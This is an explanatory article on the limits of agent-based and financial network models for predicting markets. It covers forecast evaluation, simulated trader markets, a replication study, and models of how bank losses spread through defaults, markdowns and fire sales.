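# Why markets are hard to predict: the limits of agent-based and network models

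## What does it mean to predict a market?

In a financial market, people and institutions trade shares, bonds, currencies and other claims on future money. Most methods for forecasting markets are statistical. The forecaster uses historical data to fit an equation that links tomorrow's value to past values. An agent-based model is instead a computer simulation of many individual actors, such as traders, households or banks. Each follows stated rules, and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction. A financial network model represents institutions and the loans or shared holdings that connect them, and researchers use it to trace how a loss at one spreads to others. Both drew wide attention after standard methods failed to predict the financial crisis of 2007–08. Researchers still disagree about how well either can predict markets, and they have not always meant the same thing by "predict".

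### Targets and forms

The most obvious target is the direction of a price, such as whether a share index will be higher or lower a month from now. It is hard to keep predicting this correctly. Traders who spot a reliable pattern trade on it, and Choi and Choi (2026) point out in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* that this trading can weaken the pattern until it disappears.

Volatility is the typical size of price changes over a period, whatever their direction. A forecaster can predict volatility well without being able to predict direction, because large moves tend to follow large moves, whether up or down. An index that has swung by 3% a day this week will probably swing widely next week too, but that doesn't help predict whether it will rise or fall.

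Predicting when a crash will happen is different from judging how vulnerable the financial system is to one. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013), Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, distinguished between triggers and vulnerabilities. Triggers are the events that start a crisis, and a prominent one in 2007–09 was the losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. Vulnerabilities are lasting features of the system that amplify the shock, such as close ties between institutions and high leverage (an institution's total assets divided by its own capital). A supervisor could measure every vulnerability correctly and still not know whether the trigger would come next month or in five years. A claim to have predicted a crash should therefore include a date, or at least a time window, and a count of the false alarms.

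A forecast of which institutions will fail is a list of names or a ranking by risk of failure. Failures are rare, so the share of correct answers is a poor score. If two banks out of a hundred fail in a year, a forecaster who names none is still right about 98 of them. Other forecasts are of economy-wide measures such as gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a period), inflation and unemployment. These move more slowly than share prices, and statistical agencies publish GDP late and then revise it.

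Forecasts of any of these can take several forms. A point forecast gives one number, such as an index level of 5,000 at the end of March. A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome, such as a 20% chance that the index falls by more than a tenth before then. A single outcome can't refute a 20% forecast, so testing it means collecting many such forecasts and checking whether the event followed about a fifth of them.

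A conditional forecast states what would happen if a specified event or policy occurred, without claiming that it will occur. *Macroeconomics from the bottom up*, a video page from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes one that failed. In 2006 the Federal Reserve used its statistical model of the economy to ask what would happen if house prices dropped by 20%, and the answer was "Not much." The crisis then tested that forecast. Most conditional forecasts are never tested, because the condition never occurs, and when a government does adopt a policy, nobody can observe the same economy without it.

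### Building a market from its parts

Turrell's 2016 Bank of England article, *Agent-based models*, traces the agent-based technique to the physicist Enrico Fermi. In the 1930s Fermi worked out how neutrons pass through matter by following simulated neutrons one at a time on a mechanical adding machine, using random numbers to decide the outcome of each collision. Economic models simulate people and firms, whose behaviour is much harder to write down. Farmer and Foley's 2009 essay in *Nature*, *The economy needs agent-based modelling*, describes a small model that Farmer built with two colleagues. Hedge funds buy a stock when it is cheap, partly with money borrowed from a bank, which caps their leverage. Other traders buy and sell more or less at random. In ordinary times the funds' buying steadies the price. But if the price drops while a fund is at its cap, the fund's capital shrinks proportionally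 faster than its assets, so its leverage rises above the cap and it has to sell, which pushes the price down further. In extreme cases the simulated price crashes, although no rule specifies a crash. Axtell and Farmer explain in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that to forecast with such a model, the modeller must also give every simulated household and firm a starting state that fits the measured totals, and that the data on individuals needed to do this usually do not exist.

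A network model starts from balance sheets. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 million, and B has 6 million in capital. If A fails and repays nothing, B's loss exceeds its capital, so B fails too, which exposes B's own lenders to losses. Losses can also spread between institutions that have never lent to each other but hold the same assets, because forced selling by one lowers the price for all. Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017) stress in *Network models of financial systemic risk* that these links sometimes let institutions spread their risks and at other times transmit losses.

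### Hopes after 2008

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's head of financial stability, compares the direct losses with the much larger damage that followed. Market participants believed that Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Net payouts on Lehman's contracts came to about $5 billion, yet in the months after the failure the International Monetary Fund cut its forecasts of world growth for 2009 by more than five percentage points. Haldane's explanation is that links between institutions absorb shocks within a certain range but amplify them beyond it, so modest news can bring down a system that has looked sturdy for a decade.

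The models then in use could explain little of this. Farmer and Foley sorted them into two types. Statistical models fitted to past data can forecast a few quarters ahead while conditions stay much the same, but fail when conditions change sharply. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive the economy's path from households and firms that plan rationally, and the versions that central banks relied on contained no banks. Trichet (2010), then president of the European Central Bank, said in *Reflections on the nature of monetary policy non-standard measures and finance theory*, "We felt abandoned by conventional tools." He wanted to keep the DSGE models but named agent-based modelling among the approaches that also deserved attention.

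Ambitions grew quickly. The Economist's *Agents of change* (2010) reported on a workshop in Virginia where Farmer and Robert Axtell wanted to explore whether anyone could build an agent-based model of the global economy. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) recounts how regulators wrote measures of interconnectedness into the Basel Framework, the international rules for banks. The Oxford Martin School (2016) quoted the physicist Diego Garlaschelli on a study of lending between Dutch banks, in which a network model could detect a warning signal three years before the 2008 crisis.

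Much of this enthusiasm was for explanation and for testing policies. Farmer and Foley thought useful forecasts of the real economy were possible in principle, "although this is ambitious". Turrell was more cautious, writing that agent-based models in economics are good for finding out what might happen but are not normally suited to forecasting the price of a particular asset. The same article does list some successes in forecasting electricity demand and the rate at which people repay mortgages.

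### A fair test

Reproducing the past does not show that a model can forecast. Modellers calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make its output match chosen features of real data, and a model with many free parameters can match chance events as well as regularities. It is also not enough for simulated prices to share the stylised facts of real ones, which are statistical regularities that recur across markets, such as frequent extreme moves. Choi and Choi complain that the literature has long confused calibration with validation, which means checking a model against something the modeller did not already fit. They give the evidence for six illustrative models or model families, of which only one, a model of the whole economy, has been tested out of sample.

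An out-of-sample test scores forecasts on data that the forecaster did not use to build or fit the model. Typically, the forecaster fits the model on data up to the end of 2015, forecasts January 2016, adds January's outcome to the data, forecasts February, and so on. It is easy to invalidate the test, because a researcher who tries twenty versions of the model on the held-back years and reports the best has used those years for fitting.

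The forecasts must also use only information available at the time. If a statistical agency first put growth at 0.2% and two years later revised it to −0.3%, a test that feeds the revised figure into the model uses information that no forecaster had. The researchers who found the Dutch warning signal also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew which crisis they were looking for. A supervisor in 2005 would have needed to know how often the same signal appears when no crisis follows.

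Then the model needs an opponent. A benchmark is a simple forecasting method that a more elaborate model must beat to show added value, and the right one depends on the target:

- For prices it is usually the random walk, which forecasts a future price as today's price, with or without a constant drift (a small fixed rise or fall each period).
- For a single economic series it is often an autoregression, which forecasts the series from its own past values. Next quarter's growth might come out as the long-run average plus a third of last quarter's departure from it.
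- A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several series together, so that past interest rates help to forecast inflation and past inflation helps to forecast interest rates.
- For volatility the standard opponent is GARCH, a statistical model that forecasts volatility from recent price changes and recent volatility. Its forecast jumps after a violent day and then subsides over the following days or weeks.

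A weak benchmark makes a model look better than it is. Volatility visibly comes in spells, so beating a forecast of constant volatility is no achievement if GARCH would beat that forecast too.

The most common score for point forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Because the errors are squared, one miss of ten points counts as much as a hundred misses of one point. If the ratio of the model's RMSE to the benchmark's is below 1, the model did better.

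One forecasting method may do better than another by luck, and researchers usually check for this with the Diebold-Mariano test. They take the difference between the two methods' errors at each date, usually after squaring the errors, and test whether the average difference is large compared with its own uncertainty. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, which is an average divided by its standard error, with the standard error adjusted for awkward features of the data. With plenty of data, researchers conventionally treat a value beyond about 2 as unlikely to be luck.

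### Four months of forecasts

Suppose a share is priced at 100 at the end of December. Each month, a model forecasts the next month-end price, while a random walk without drift forecasts no change. The error is the actual price minus the forecast.

| Month | Actual price | Model's forecast | Model's error | Random walk's forecast | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 102 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
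| February | 101 | 103 | −2 | 102 | −1 |
| March | 104 | 102 | 2 | 101 | 3 |
| April | 103 | 104 | −1 | 104 | −1 |

The model's squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Their mean is 2.5, so the RMSE, its square root, is about 1.58. The random walk's squared errors are 4, 1, 9 and 1, which have a mean of 3.75 and give an RMSE of about 1.94. The ratio of the model's RMSE to the random walk's is about 0.82, so the model's typical error is about 18% smaller.

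Without March, the squared errors add up to 6 for both methods and the ratio is exactly 1, so the whole advantage came from that one month. Month by month, the random walk's squared error exceeds the model's by 3, −3, 5 and 0, which average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The standard error of the average is 3.5 divided by the square root of four, or 1.75, which gives a Diebold-Mariano statistic of about 0.7. With only four observations, the statistic would have to pass roughly 3.2, rather than 2, to be significant. Even winning all four months would have been weak evidence, since a model no better than its rival, with an even chance each month, does that one time in sixteen. If the average advantage and the scatter both stayed the same, the statistic would take about 32 months to reach 2.

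Forecasting advantages in real markets tend to be much smaller than 18%. *Agent-Based Models in Finance* (Lux, 2024), a set of lecture slides, reports forecasts of the German stock market from a statistical model patterned on an agent-based one. The statistical model used a weekly survey of investors' mood. Lux fitted it on the first 150 weeks of data and tested it against a random walk with drift from mid-2007 to the end of 2010. One week ahead, its mean squared errors were 1.002 to 1.004 times those of the random walk, which is slightly worse. For returns over eight weeks, the ratio fell to about 0.966, or an RMSE ratio of about 0.98. None of the improvements was statistically significant by the Diebold-Mariano test.

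Forecasts over longer horizons are also harder to evaluate because they can overlap. If a forecaster issues an eight-week forecast every week, consecutive forecasts share seven of their eight weeks. One violent week then affects eight forecasts in a row, and a model that happens to get it right is credited eight times. Lux's test window holds about 180 weeks but only some 22 separate eight-week periods, and 22 is the better guide to the amount of evidence. The Diebold-Mariano test corrects for this overlap by estimating how far neighbouring errors move together and adjusting the standard error to match. In small samples, the correction can fail. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that for forecasts several steps ahead the estimated variance is frequently negative, which is impossible for a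 true variance, and the standard formula then gives no usable statistic.

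## How do agent-based market models work, and what does a realistic simulation prove?

Most agent-based market models repeat a short cycle thousands of times. At the start of each cycle, every simulated trader forecasts the next price, usually from past prices and an estimate of fundamental value, which is what the asset would be worth based only on its expected future income. The trader then places an order based on the forecast. In many models, traders buy more the further the forecast is above the current price, and less if the forecast is uncertain or they dislike risk.

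The orders then set the price in one of two ways. Some modellers compute the price at which total demand equals the number of shares. If we ignore interest, dividends and risk, that price is the average forecast, so if half the traders expect 100 and half expect 110, it is 105. Other modellers include a market maker, a dealer who fills every order and then raises the price if there was more buying than selling, or lowers it if there was less. At the end of the period, traders compare how well different rules have done, and some switch to one that has recently earned more or forecast better. The next period therefore starts with a different mix of traders, which depends on the prices their own trading produced.

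### The Santa Fe market

The best-known early example is the Santa Fe Institute's artificial stock market. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes a version with 25 traders, who divide their money between one share and a risk-free bond. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each of which pairs a condition with a forecast. For example, if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend, a rule might forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. Each trader acts on the rules that have been most accurate among those whose conditions fit the current market. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaces each trader's worst rules with new ones made by altering or combining others.

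The main experiment compared two speeds of learning, with 25 runs of 250,000 periods at each. When the learning algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, the price settled close to what identical, fully rational traders would have set, trading was light, and there were no bubbles. When it ran every 250 periods, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, trading volume was about three times as high, and volatility came in spells, as it does in IBM's daily stock returns.

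Rules that relied on past price trends also spread and persisted in the faster-learning market but died out in the slower one. The model allowed such rules, but traders had no reason to keep them unless the rules forecast well. A few such rules can support one another. If several traders happen to expect a rising price to keep rising, their buying helps push it up.

The simulated market only partly resembled real ones. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme moves that is zero for a normal bell curve, was 0.34 in the faster-learning market, whereas values of several units are common for daily share returns. Arthur and colleagues considered the cause of the realistic patterns an open question, but conjectured that a newly successful rule changes the market, which leads other traders to change their rules, in cascades. When they made traders update their opinion of each rule faster, volatility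 became more persistent, as the conjecture implies. In early trials, they also froze the rules of some successful traders and put those traders back much later, when they did worse than average because the market had changed.

### Switching to what has paid

With 2,500 evolving rules, it is hard to tell which of them caused a particular crash. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) used only a few types of trader, which made much of the model solvable on paper. Two types recur throughout this literature: fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to fundamental value, and trend followers, who expect recent price moves to continue.

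Let x be the price's deviation from fundamental value. As Hommes (2005) sets the model out in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, the price in period t satisfies

(1 + r) x(t) = n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …

where r is the interest rate, n₁ is the share of traders using rule 1, and f₁ is the deviation which that rule forecasts. The shares depend on recent profits:

n₁ = exp(βU₁) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + …]

Here U₁ is the latest profit from rule 1, minus any cost of using it. The parameter β, the intensity of choice, measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. When β is zero, they ignore profit and divide equally among the rules. When it is very high, nearly all of them use the most profitable rule. Suppose there are two rules and β is 1. If trend following has just earned one unit less than the other rule, 27% of traders use it. If it has earned 0.4 units more, 60% do. If β were 3, those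 shares would be 5% and 77%.

### A price swing without news

These shares can decide whether a disturbance dies out. Suppose that fundamental value stays at 100 and that interest is zero. Fundamentalists forecast a deviation of zero. Trend followers take the latest change in the deviation and multiply it by 2, their reaction strength. (The trend followers in Hommes's own examples extrapolate the deviation itself, rather than its latest change.) The price equation becomes

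x(t) = k[x(t−1) − x(t−2)]

where k is the trend followers' share times their reaction strength. A 27% share gives k = 0.54, and a 60% share gives k = 1.2.

Suppose a single large purchase lifts the price from 100 to 110, so x(−1) = 0 and x(0) = 10. With the smaller share, the next deviation is 0.54 × (10 − 0) = 5.4, and the one after that is 0.54 × (5.4 − 10), or about −2.5. The table continues both cases with the shares held fixed.

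| Period | Deviation with 27% trend followers | Deviation with 60% trend followers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −4.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −16.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −6.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 22.6 |
| 8 | −0.9 | 12.0 |

With 60% trend followers, the price reaches 122.6 in period 7, although fundamental value has never moved. For any k between 0 and 4, the price oscillates and the swings scale by a factor of √k each period, about 0.73 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. The swings grow once k exceeds 1, which at this reaction strength happens when more than half the traders follow the trend.

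Swings that grew for ever would soon make the price negative. In the full model, the share of traders using each strategy changes with profits, and the outcome depends on β, which measures how sharply traders respond to profit. In an example from Hommes, fundamentalists must pay for research and trend following is free. The price stays at fundamental value until β reaches about 2.37. Beyond that it settles above or below fundamental value, and once β passes about 3.33 the price begins to cycle. At still higher values of β the price becomes chaotic, meaning that it fluctuates irregularly even though the equations contain no randomness. Research is worth little when the price is near fundamental value, so the more sharply traders respond to profit, the more of them stop paying for it. That leaves fewer traders to correct the price when it strays.

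Prices can keep fluctuating even when research is free. Hommes describes a market of fundamentalists, permanent optimists and permanent pessimists in which no rule costs anything to use. As β grows without limit, the price settles into a cycle that repeats every four periods, and all three groups earn the same average profit. The optimists and pessimists therefore survive indefinitely, whereas Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that irrational speculators would lose money to rational ones and disappear.

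### Herding

Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi built a simulated market in which traders also copy one another. *Testing for Non-Linear Structure in an Artificial Financial Market* (Chen, Lux and Marchesi, 2000) describes a version with 500 traders. The trend followers are either optimists, who buy, or pessimists, who sell. A pessimist is more likely to become an optimist when most other trend followers are optimistic or the price is rising. Traders also switch between trend following and fundamentalism by comparing profits. Each switch is random, with a probability that depends on these influences. A market maker adjusts the price in steps of 0.1%.

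News in the model consists of changes in fundamental value, which by design follow a normal distribution with a constant spread. The news therefore has neither an excess of extreme moves nor distinct quiet and busy periods. The simulated prices have both, so these patterns must come from the trading.

When the price equals fundamental value and has no trend, neither strategy earns more than the other, so the mix of traders drifts at random. Sometimes the share of trend followers drifts towards a critical level, beyond which small gaps between price and value grow, as in the right-hand column of the table. But a large gap makes fundamentalism profitable again, so traders switch back to it, and the market calms down until the share of trend followers next drifts up.

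### Why the simulations look real

Researchers judge such models mainly by whether they reproduce the stylised facts of real markets:

- Returns, the percentage changes in price, have almost no correlation from one day to the next.
- Extreme returns are much more common than under a normal distribution. The frequency of moves larger than some size falls roughly as that size raised to a power between −2 and −4. At −3, moves twice as large are eight times as rare.
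- Volatility clusters, and the clustering fades slowly: the size of today's move still says a little about the size of moves 100 trading days later.
- Trading volume is high, comes in spells of its own, and tends to be higher when volatility is.
- Prices can depart from fundamental value for long periods, with occasional bubbles and crashes.

Switching and herding explain the clustering because a mix of traders that makes the market turbulent takes time to change. They also explain the extreme moves, because they produce a mixture of calm and turbulent days. Suppose that daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8% on nine days out of ten and 2.5% on the tenth, and follow a normal distribution within each kind of day. A move of more than 5% then happens about once in 220 trading days. The standard deviation over all days is 1.1%, and a single normal distribution with that standard deviation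 would produce such a move about once in 800 years.

The lack of correlation between returns takes more care to reproduce. Franke and Westerhoff (2011), in *Why a Simple Herding Model May Generate the Stylized Facts*, point out that strong trend following would make one day's return resemble the previous day's, while strong fundamentalist trading would make returns tend to reverse. A model matches real markets in this respect only if the two effects roughly cancel out or are both weak.

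### Many models, the same facts

Franke and Westerhoff's own model reproduces the same facts with a different mechanism. Fundamental value is constant, and traders move between the two groups partly by herding. Each group's orders include a random element that represents differences among its members. This element is larger for trend followers, so the market is noisier when they are in the majority. If the price moves too far from fundamental value, traders return to fundamentalism and the noise subsides.

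With the estimated parameters, the trading rules contribute little to each day's orders. After a 1% rise in the price, the average trend follower orders about 0.02 units more because of the trend. The random part of the order has a standard deviation of 1.85 units, about 80 times as large. When the price is 10% away from fundamental value, the average fundamentalist orders about 0.02 units because of the gap, while the random part has a standard deviation of 0.78. These traders are close to trading at random, yet a simulated run of 6,867 days shows bursts of volatility much like those of the S&P 500. When Franke and Westerhoff fitted the same framework to the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark, the estimates for the trend followers' reaction and for their random orders were both zero, so traders in that version choose between fundamentalism and not trading.

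Many agent-based models reproduce features of real markets. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) describes a model in which volatility clustering arises from fundamentalists and trend followers whose numbers change through evolutionary learning. Mignot and Westerhoff's (2024) currency market model produces bubbles, crashes, extreme returns and clustered volatility, with returns that are uncorrelated over time.

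An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Extreme returns are evidence against a model in which identical rational traders receive steady, normally distributed news. They don't show whether real volatility comes from traders learning to follow trends, herds that outgrow a critical size, or one group's noisier orders, because simulations of all three produce extreme returns. A realistic simulation proves that its mechanism can produce the pattern, but not that the mechanism is at work in an actual market or that the model can forecast prices.

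The choice of parameters raises the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that their model needed no fine-tuning. They adjusted it only to keep price changes within a realistic range, and other settings gave wilder or calmer markets with the same statistical character. This strengthens the model as an explanation, since the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers, but weakens it for prediction. If many settings produce the same stylised facts, they aren't enough to identify the right one, and the example above shows how much can depend on a single share. Matching the exact size of each fact, not just its presence, narrows the range. Franke and Westerhoff chose their parameters to match nine statistics of S&P 500 returns from 1980 to early 2007, and they report that this constrained the values well, but the method assumed that their model was the right one.

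Economists call the broader objection the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Bounded rationality means acting with limited information and limited ability to calculate. In a given model, agents can usually be fully rational in only one way but can fall short in countless ways, so a modeller who can choose freely among those ways can reproduce almost anything.

Modellers reply that their choice of trading rules is not arbitrary. Hommes argues that a rule affects market prices only if many traders use it, and that many traders are unlikely to settle on the same complicated rule. Evidence on individual behaviour can narrow the choice further. Franke and Westerhoff cite questionnaires and laboratory experiments as support for dividing traders into fundamentalists and trend followers. They also cite a survey finding that the further a price has moved from fundamental value, the more professionals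 expect it to return.

This is a good response to the criticism that the trader types are invented, but it gives less support to the details that drive the results. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, volatility clusters because trend followers' orders are more than twice as noisy as fundamentalists' orders. Franke and Westerhoff got that ratio by fitting the model to the same share index it is meant to explain. Records of individual traders' orders could test the ratio independently.

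### Rerunning someone else's market

All of this assumes that a published simulation does what its description says, which researchers rarely check. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026), in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, note that independent replication is especially uncommon for market models. The designers of the Santa Fe market released its code, and others rewrote it in several programming languages, but differences in how computers round numbers could still make its behaviour diverge.

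They studied an influential 2016 model by Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman, in which traders buy and sell a single asset on one or two exchanges. When there are two, ordinary traders may see the other exchange's prices only after a delay. A faster trader can then use latency arbitrage, buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the more expensive one before the others see the difference. Wah and Wellman concluded that latency arbitrage generally reduced the total gains from trade, and that splitting the market between two exchanges had mixed effects. Policy documents and studies of market design have cited the model.

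Ratliff-Crain and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description and ran each setting 500,000 times, ten times as often as the original study. Their averages matched the published ones in all three settings with one exchange, but in none of the settings with two. They then ran code that the original team had released with a later paper. The unmodified code matched none of the published averages, and it appeared to have a bug that treated every order as a purchase when routing it to an exchange.

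The released code did differ from the replication in one trading rule, which the 2016 paper had described in two sentences. Under this rule, a trader trades immediately if the current quote offers a large enough fraction of the hoped-for gain. The replicators had assumed that traders would look at the quotes from both exchanges and trade at the quoted price. In the released code, traders look only at their own exchange and offer the full amount that the asset is worth to them. If their order then goes to the wrong exchange because of delayed information, they may gain nothing. The table gives the average total gains of ordinary traders in one of the three simulated environments. Where there is a delay, it is 100 time steps.

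| Market | Published in 2016 | Rebuilt from the description | Rebuilt with the rule from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no delay | 11,807 | 11,647 | 11,849 |
| Two exchanges, delay | 10,373 | 12,353 | 10,165 |
| Two exchanges, delay and a fast trader | 5,919 | 11,087 | 4,886 |

In the published results, adding a delayed second exchange with a fast trader reduced ordinary traders' gains by more than two fifths, but in the version rebuilt from the description, the same change slightly increased them. Across the experiments with the rebuilt version, a second exchange shortened the wait for a trade and usually increased traders' gains. These experiments also supported one of the original conclusions, that adding the fast trader to a market already split in two generally lowers total gains.

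Using the rule from the code made most of the qualitative patterns match the original again, but the averages still did not match in any setting with a delay. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues argue that their own reading of the rule fits the 2016 description better because it lets traders use all the information they have. They did not test either version against real trading data, so their results can't show whether a second exchange helps or harms traders in practice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, had already said in 2024 that market simulations were not mature enough to guide its policymaking.

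## How do network models trace losses between banks?

The simulated traders in the previous section affect one another mainly through prices, but banks are also linked by contracts. To trace losses between banks, a modeller imposes a loss on one or more of them and calculates where it ends up. Contagion is the spread of losses or failures from one institution to others. A failed bank may leave debts unpaid, a weakened bank's debts may lose value before it fails, and a bank that has to sell assets may push down their price for every other holder.

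### Unpaid debts

When a bank fails, what it can repay depends on what other banks repay it, which may depend in turn on what it repays them. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard solution to this circular problem in 2001. As Caccioli and colleagues set it out, bank i pays its creditors

pᵢ = min[dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢpⱼ]

Here dᵢ is everything bank i owes, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, pⱼ is the total that bank j pays its creditors, and πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. The sum is what bank i collects from other banks. A bank pays in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its creditors divide this in proportion to their claims. To find the payments, a computer starts with every bank paying in full, works out which ones can't, lowers their payments, and repeats until nothing changes. Under mild conditions there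 is only one solution.

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, give an example with one large bank at the centre of four smaller ones. The large bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to creditors outside the network and 10 to each small bank, so its capital is 10. Each small bank has outside assets of 50 plus its claim of 10 on the large bank, and owes outsiders 55, so its capital is 5. If the large bank loses 80, it has 70 left to meet debts of 140 and pays half of each. The small banks receive 5 instead of 10, which wipes out their capital but leaves them just able to pay their debts. If the large bank loses any more than 80, all five banks default.

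Suppose the centre loses 94. It pays 40% of its debts, so each small bank receives 4 and falls 1 short of what it owes. The centre's owners lose 10 and its outside creditors lose 60. The small banks' owners lose 20 in total, and those banks' outside creditors lose 4. These losses add up to the original 94, because the Eisenberg-Noe model redistributes losses but can't increase them. Real bankruptcies also destroy value through legal fees, delays and hurried sales, so later versions of the model reduce the value of a failed bank's assets before its creditors divide them.

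### How much can defaults alone add?

Glasserman and Young derived limits on this kind of contagion that hold for any pattern of links. In the example, the centre can lose at most its 150 of outside assets. Its own capital absorbs the first 10, so its creditors lose at most 140. The small banks hold two sevenths of its debts, so they lose at most 40. Their combined capital is only 20, so the centre's losses can make them all fail, which could not happen if their combined capital were more than 40.

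Bank i cannot make every bank in a group fail if their combined capital exceeds βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ), where βᵢ is the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions, cᵢ is its outside assets and wᵢ is its capital. Glasserman and Young estimated this limit for 50 large European banks, using data that regulators published in 2011. On average it was 3.2 times the bank's own capital. One failure could therefore still bring down several banks of similar size, but they also found that those banks would usually be unlikely to fail this way. One of the five largest banks was less likely to bring down two others in the top 50 than all three were to fail from separate losses of their own, unless the two were near the bottom of the list.

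They also compared expected losses in the network, L, with expected losses if all links between banks were removed, L₀:

L / L₀ ≤ 1 + Σδᵢcᵢ / [(1 − β⁺)Σcᵢ]

In this formula, δᵢ is the probability that bank i's direct losses exceed its capital, and β⁺ is the highest βᵢ of any bank. If δᵢ is 1% for every bank and β⁺ is 0.43, which is their estimate for Europe, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.01/0.57. Links between banks then add at most 1.75% to expected losses. Even if each failure destroyed extra value equal to half the bank's shortfall, the links would add at most 4.2%.

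These percentages are averages over good and bad years. In the same calculation, each unit of a bank's losses beyond its capital can lead to up to 1/0.57, or about 1.75, units of unpaid debt across the system. Links between banks could therefore matter a good deal in the rare year when banks fail.

There is little historical evidence on whether losses on loans to other banks can cause a bank to fail. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, knew of no such failure, although the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 came close to causing one. But governments have rescued most of the banks whose collapse might have caused others to fail.

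Glasserman and Young argue that large losses need some other channel, not that contagion is unimportant. They cite the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules. It estimated that in the 2007–09 crisis, about two thirds of the losses banks attributed to their counterparties' weakness came from falls in the market value of contracts, and only about a third from actual defaults.

### Losses before default

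Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank in 2012 to capture such falls in value. If a bank loses part of its capital, it is more likely to default, so its debts are worth less to its lenders. DebtRank follows hᵢ(t), the fraction of bank i's original capital that it has lost by step t:

hᵢ(t+1) = min[1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ/Eᵢ)hⱼ(t)]

Wᵢⱼ is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, and Eᵢ is bank i's original capital. The sum covers only banks that have just suffered their first loss, because in the original version each bank passes on losses only once.

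In the earlier example, bank A owes bank B 10 million and B has capital of 6 million. If A loses 30% of its capital, B marks down its loan by 30% and loses 3 million, half its capital. If bank C has lent B 4 million and has capital of 8 million, C then marks down its loan by half and loses 2 million, a quarter of its capital. In the Eisenberg-Noe model, B and C would lose nothing, since A can still pay.

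*What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) explains that passing on only a bank's first loss can understate the damage, particularly where banks lend to one another in loops. In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) changed the rule so that banks pass on later losses too. Suppose two banks have each lent the other half the value of their capital, and each loses 10% of its capital on other business. Under the original rule, each loses 15% in total. Under the revised rule, further markdowns of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on bring the total to 20%. If each had lent the other 1.2 times its capital, every round of markdowns would be larger than the last, and both banks would fail.

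Bardoscia and colleagues applied the revised rule to the largest listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. They reduced the value of every bank's assets outside the interbank market by 0.5%, and found that the network multiplied the initial shock by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. This result contrasts sharply with Glasserman and Young's, although they used a different measure, expected losses.

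Much of the contrast comes from DebtRank's assumption that a loan loses value by the same percentage as the borrower loses capital. Yet a bank that has lost 30% of its capital is still solvent and may well repay in full. Caccioli and colleagues describe a more general version, which replaces hⱼ in the sum with hⱼ exp[α(hⱼ − 1)]. When α is zero, this is the DebtRank rule, and when α is very large, only actual defaults matter. If α is 5, A's 30% loss reduces the value of its debt by only 0.9%, and B loses about 90,000 instead of 3 million. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes such non-linear versions as more realistic, but the right value of α can't be determined from a list of who lent to whom, because it depends on how lenders revalue loans to a troubled bank.

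DebtRank's simple rule can also miss some kinds of escalation. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) tested every pair of banks in a reconstructed network of 19. When two banks failed together, the losses were no greater than the sum of the losses from each failing alone.

### Forced sales

When forced selling causes losses for other holders of the same assets, economists call it a fire sale. Many models assume that banks try to keep their leverage at a target level. If a bank has assets A, capital E and target leverage λ, it sells assets worth

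γ(A − λE)

where γ is the fraction of the gap that it closes at once.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, so its leverage is 10. Some of its borrowers default, and its assets fall by 5% to 95. Its debts are still 90, so its capital is now 5 and its leverage is 19. To return to 10 immediately (γ = 1), it must sell assets worth 95 − 10 × 5 = 45 and use the money to repay debt. The sale is nine times the original loss. At a target leverage of 20, the same loss would force the bank to sell assets worth 19 times the loss.

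The effect on others depends on how far the sale moves the price. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) notes that modellers usually assume the price falls in proportion to the amount sold. In one common version,

p = p₀(1 − as)

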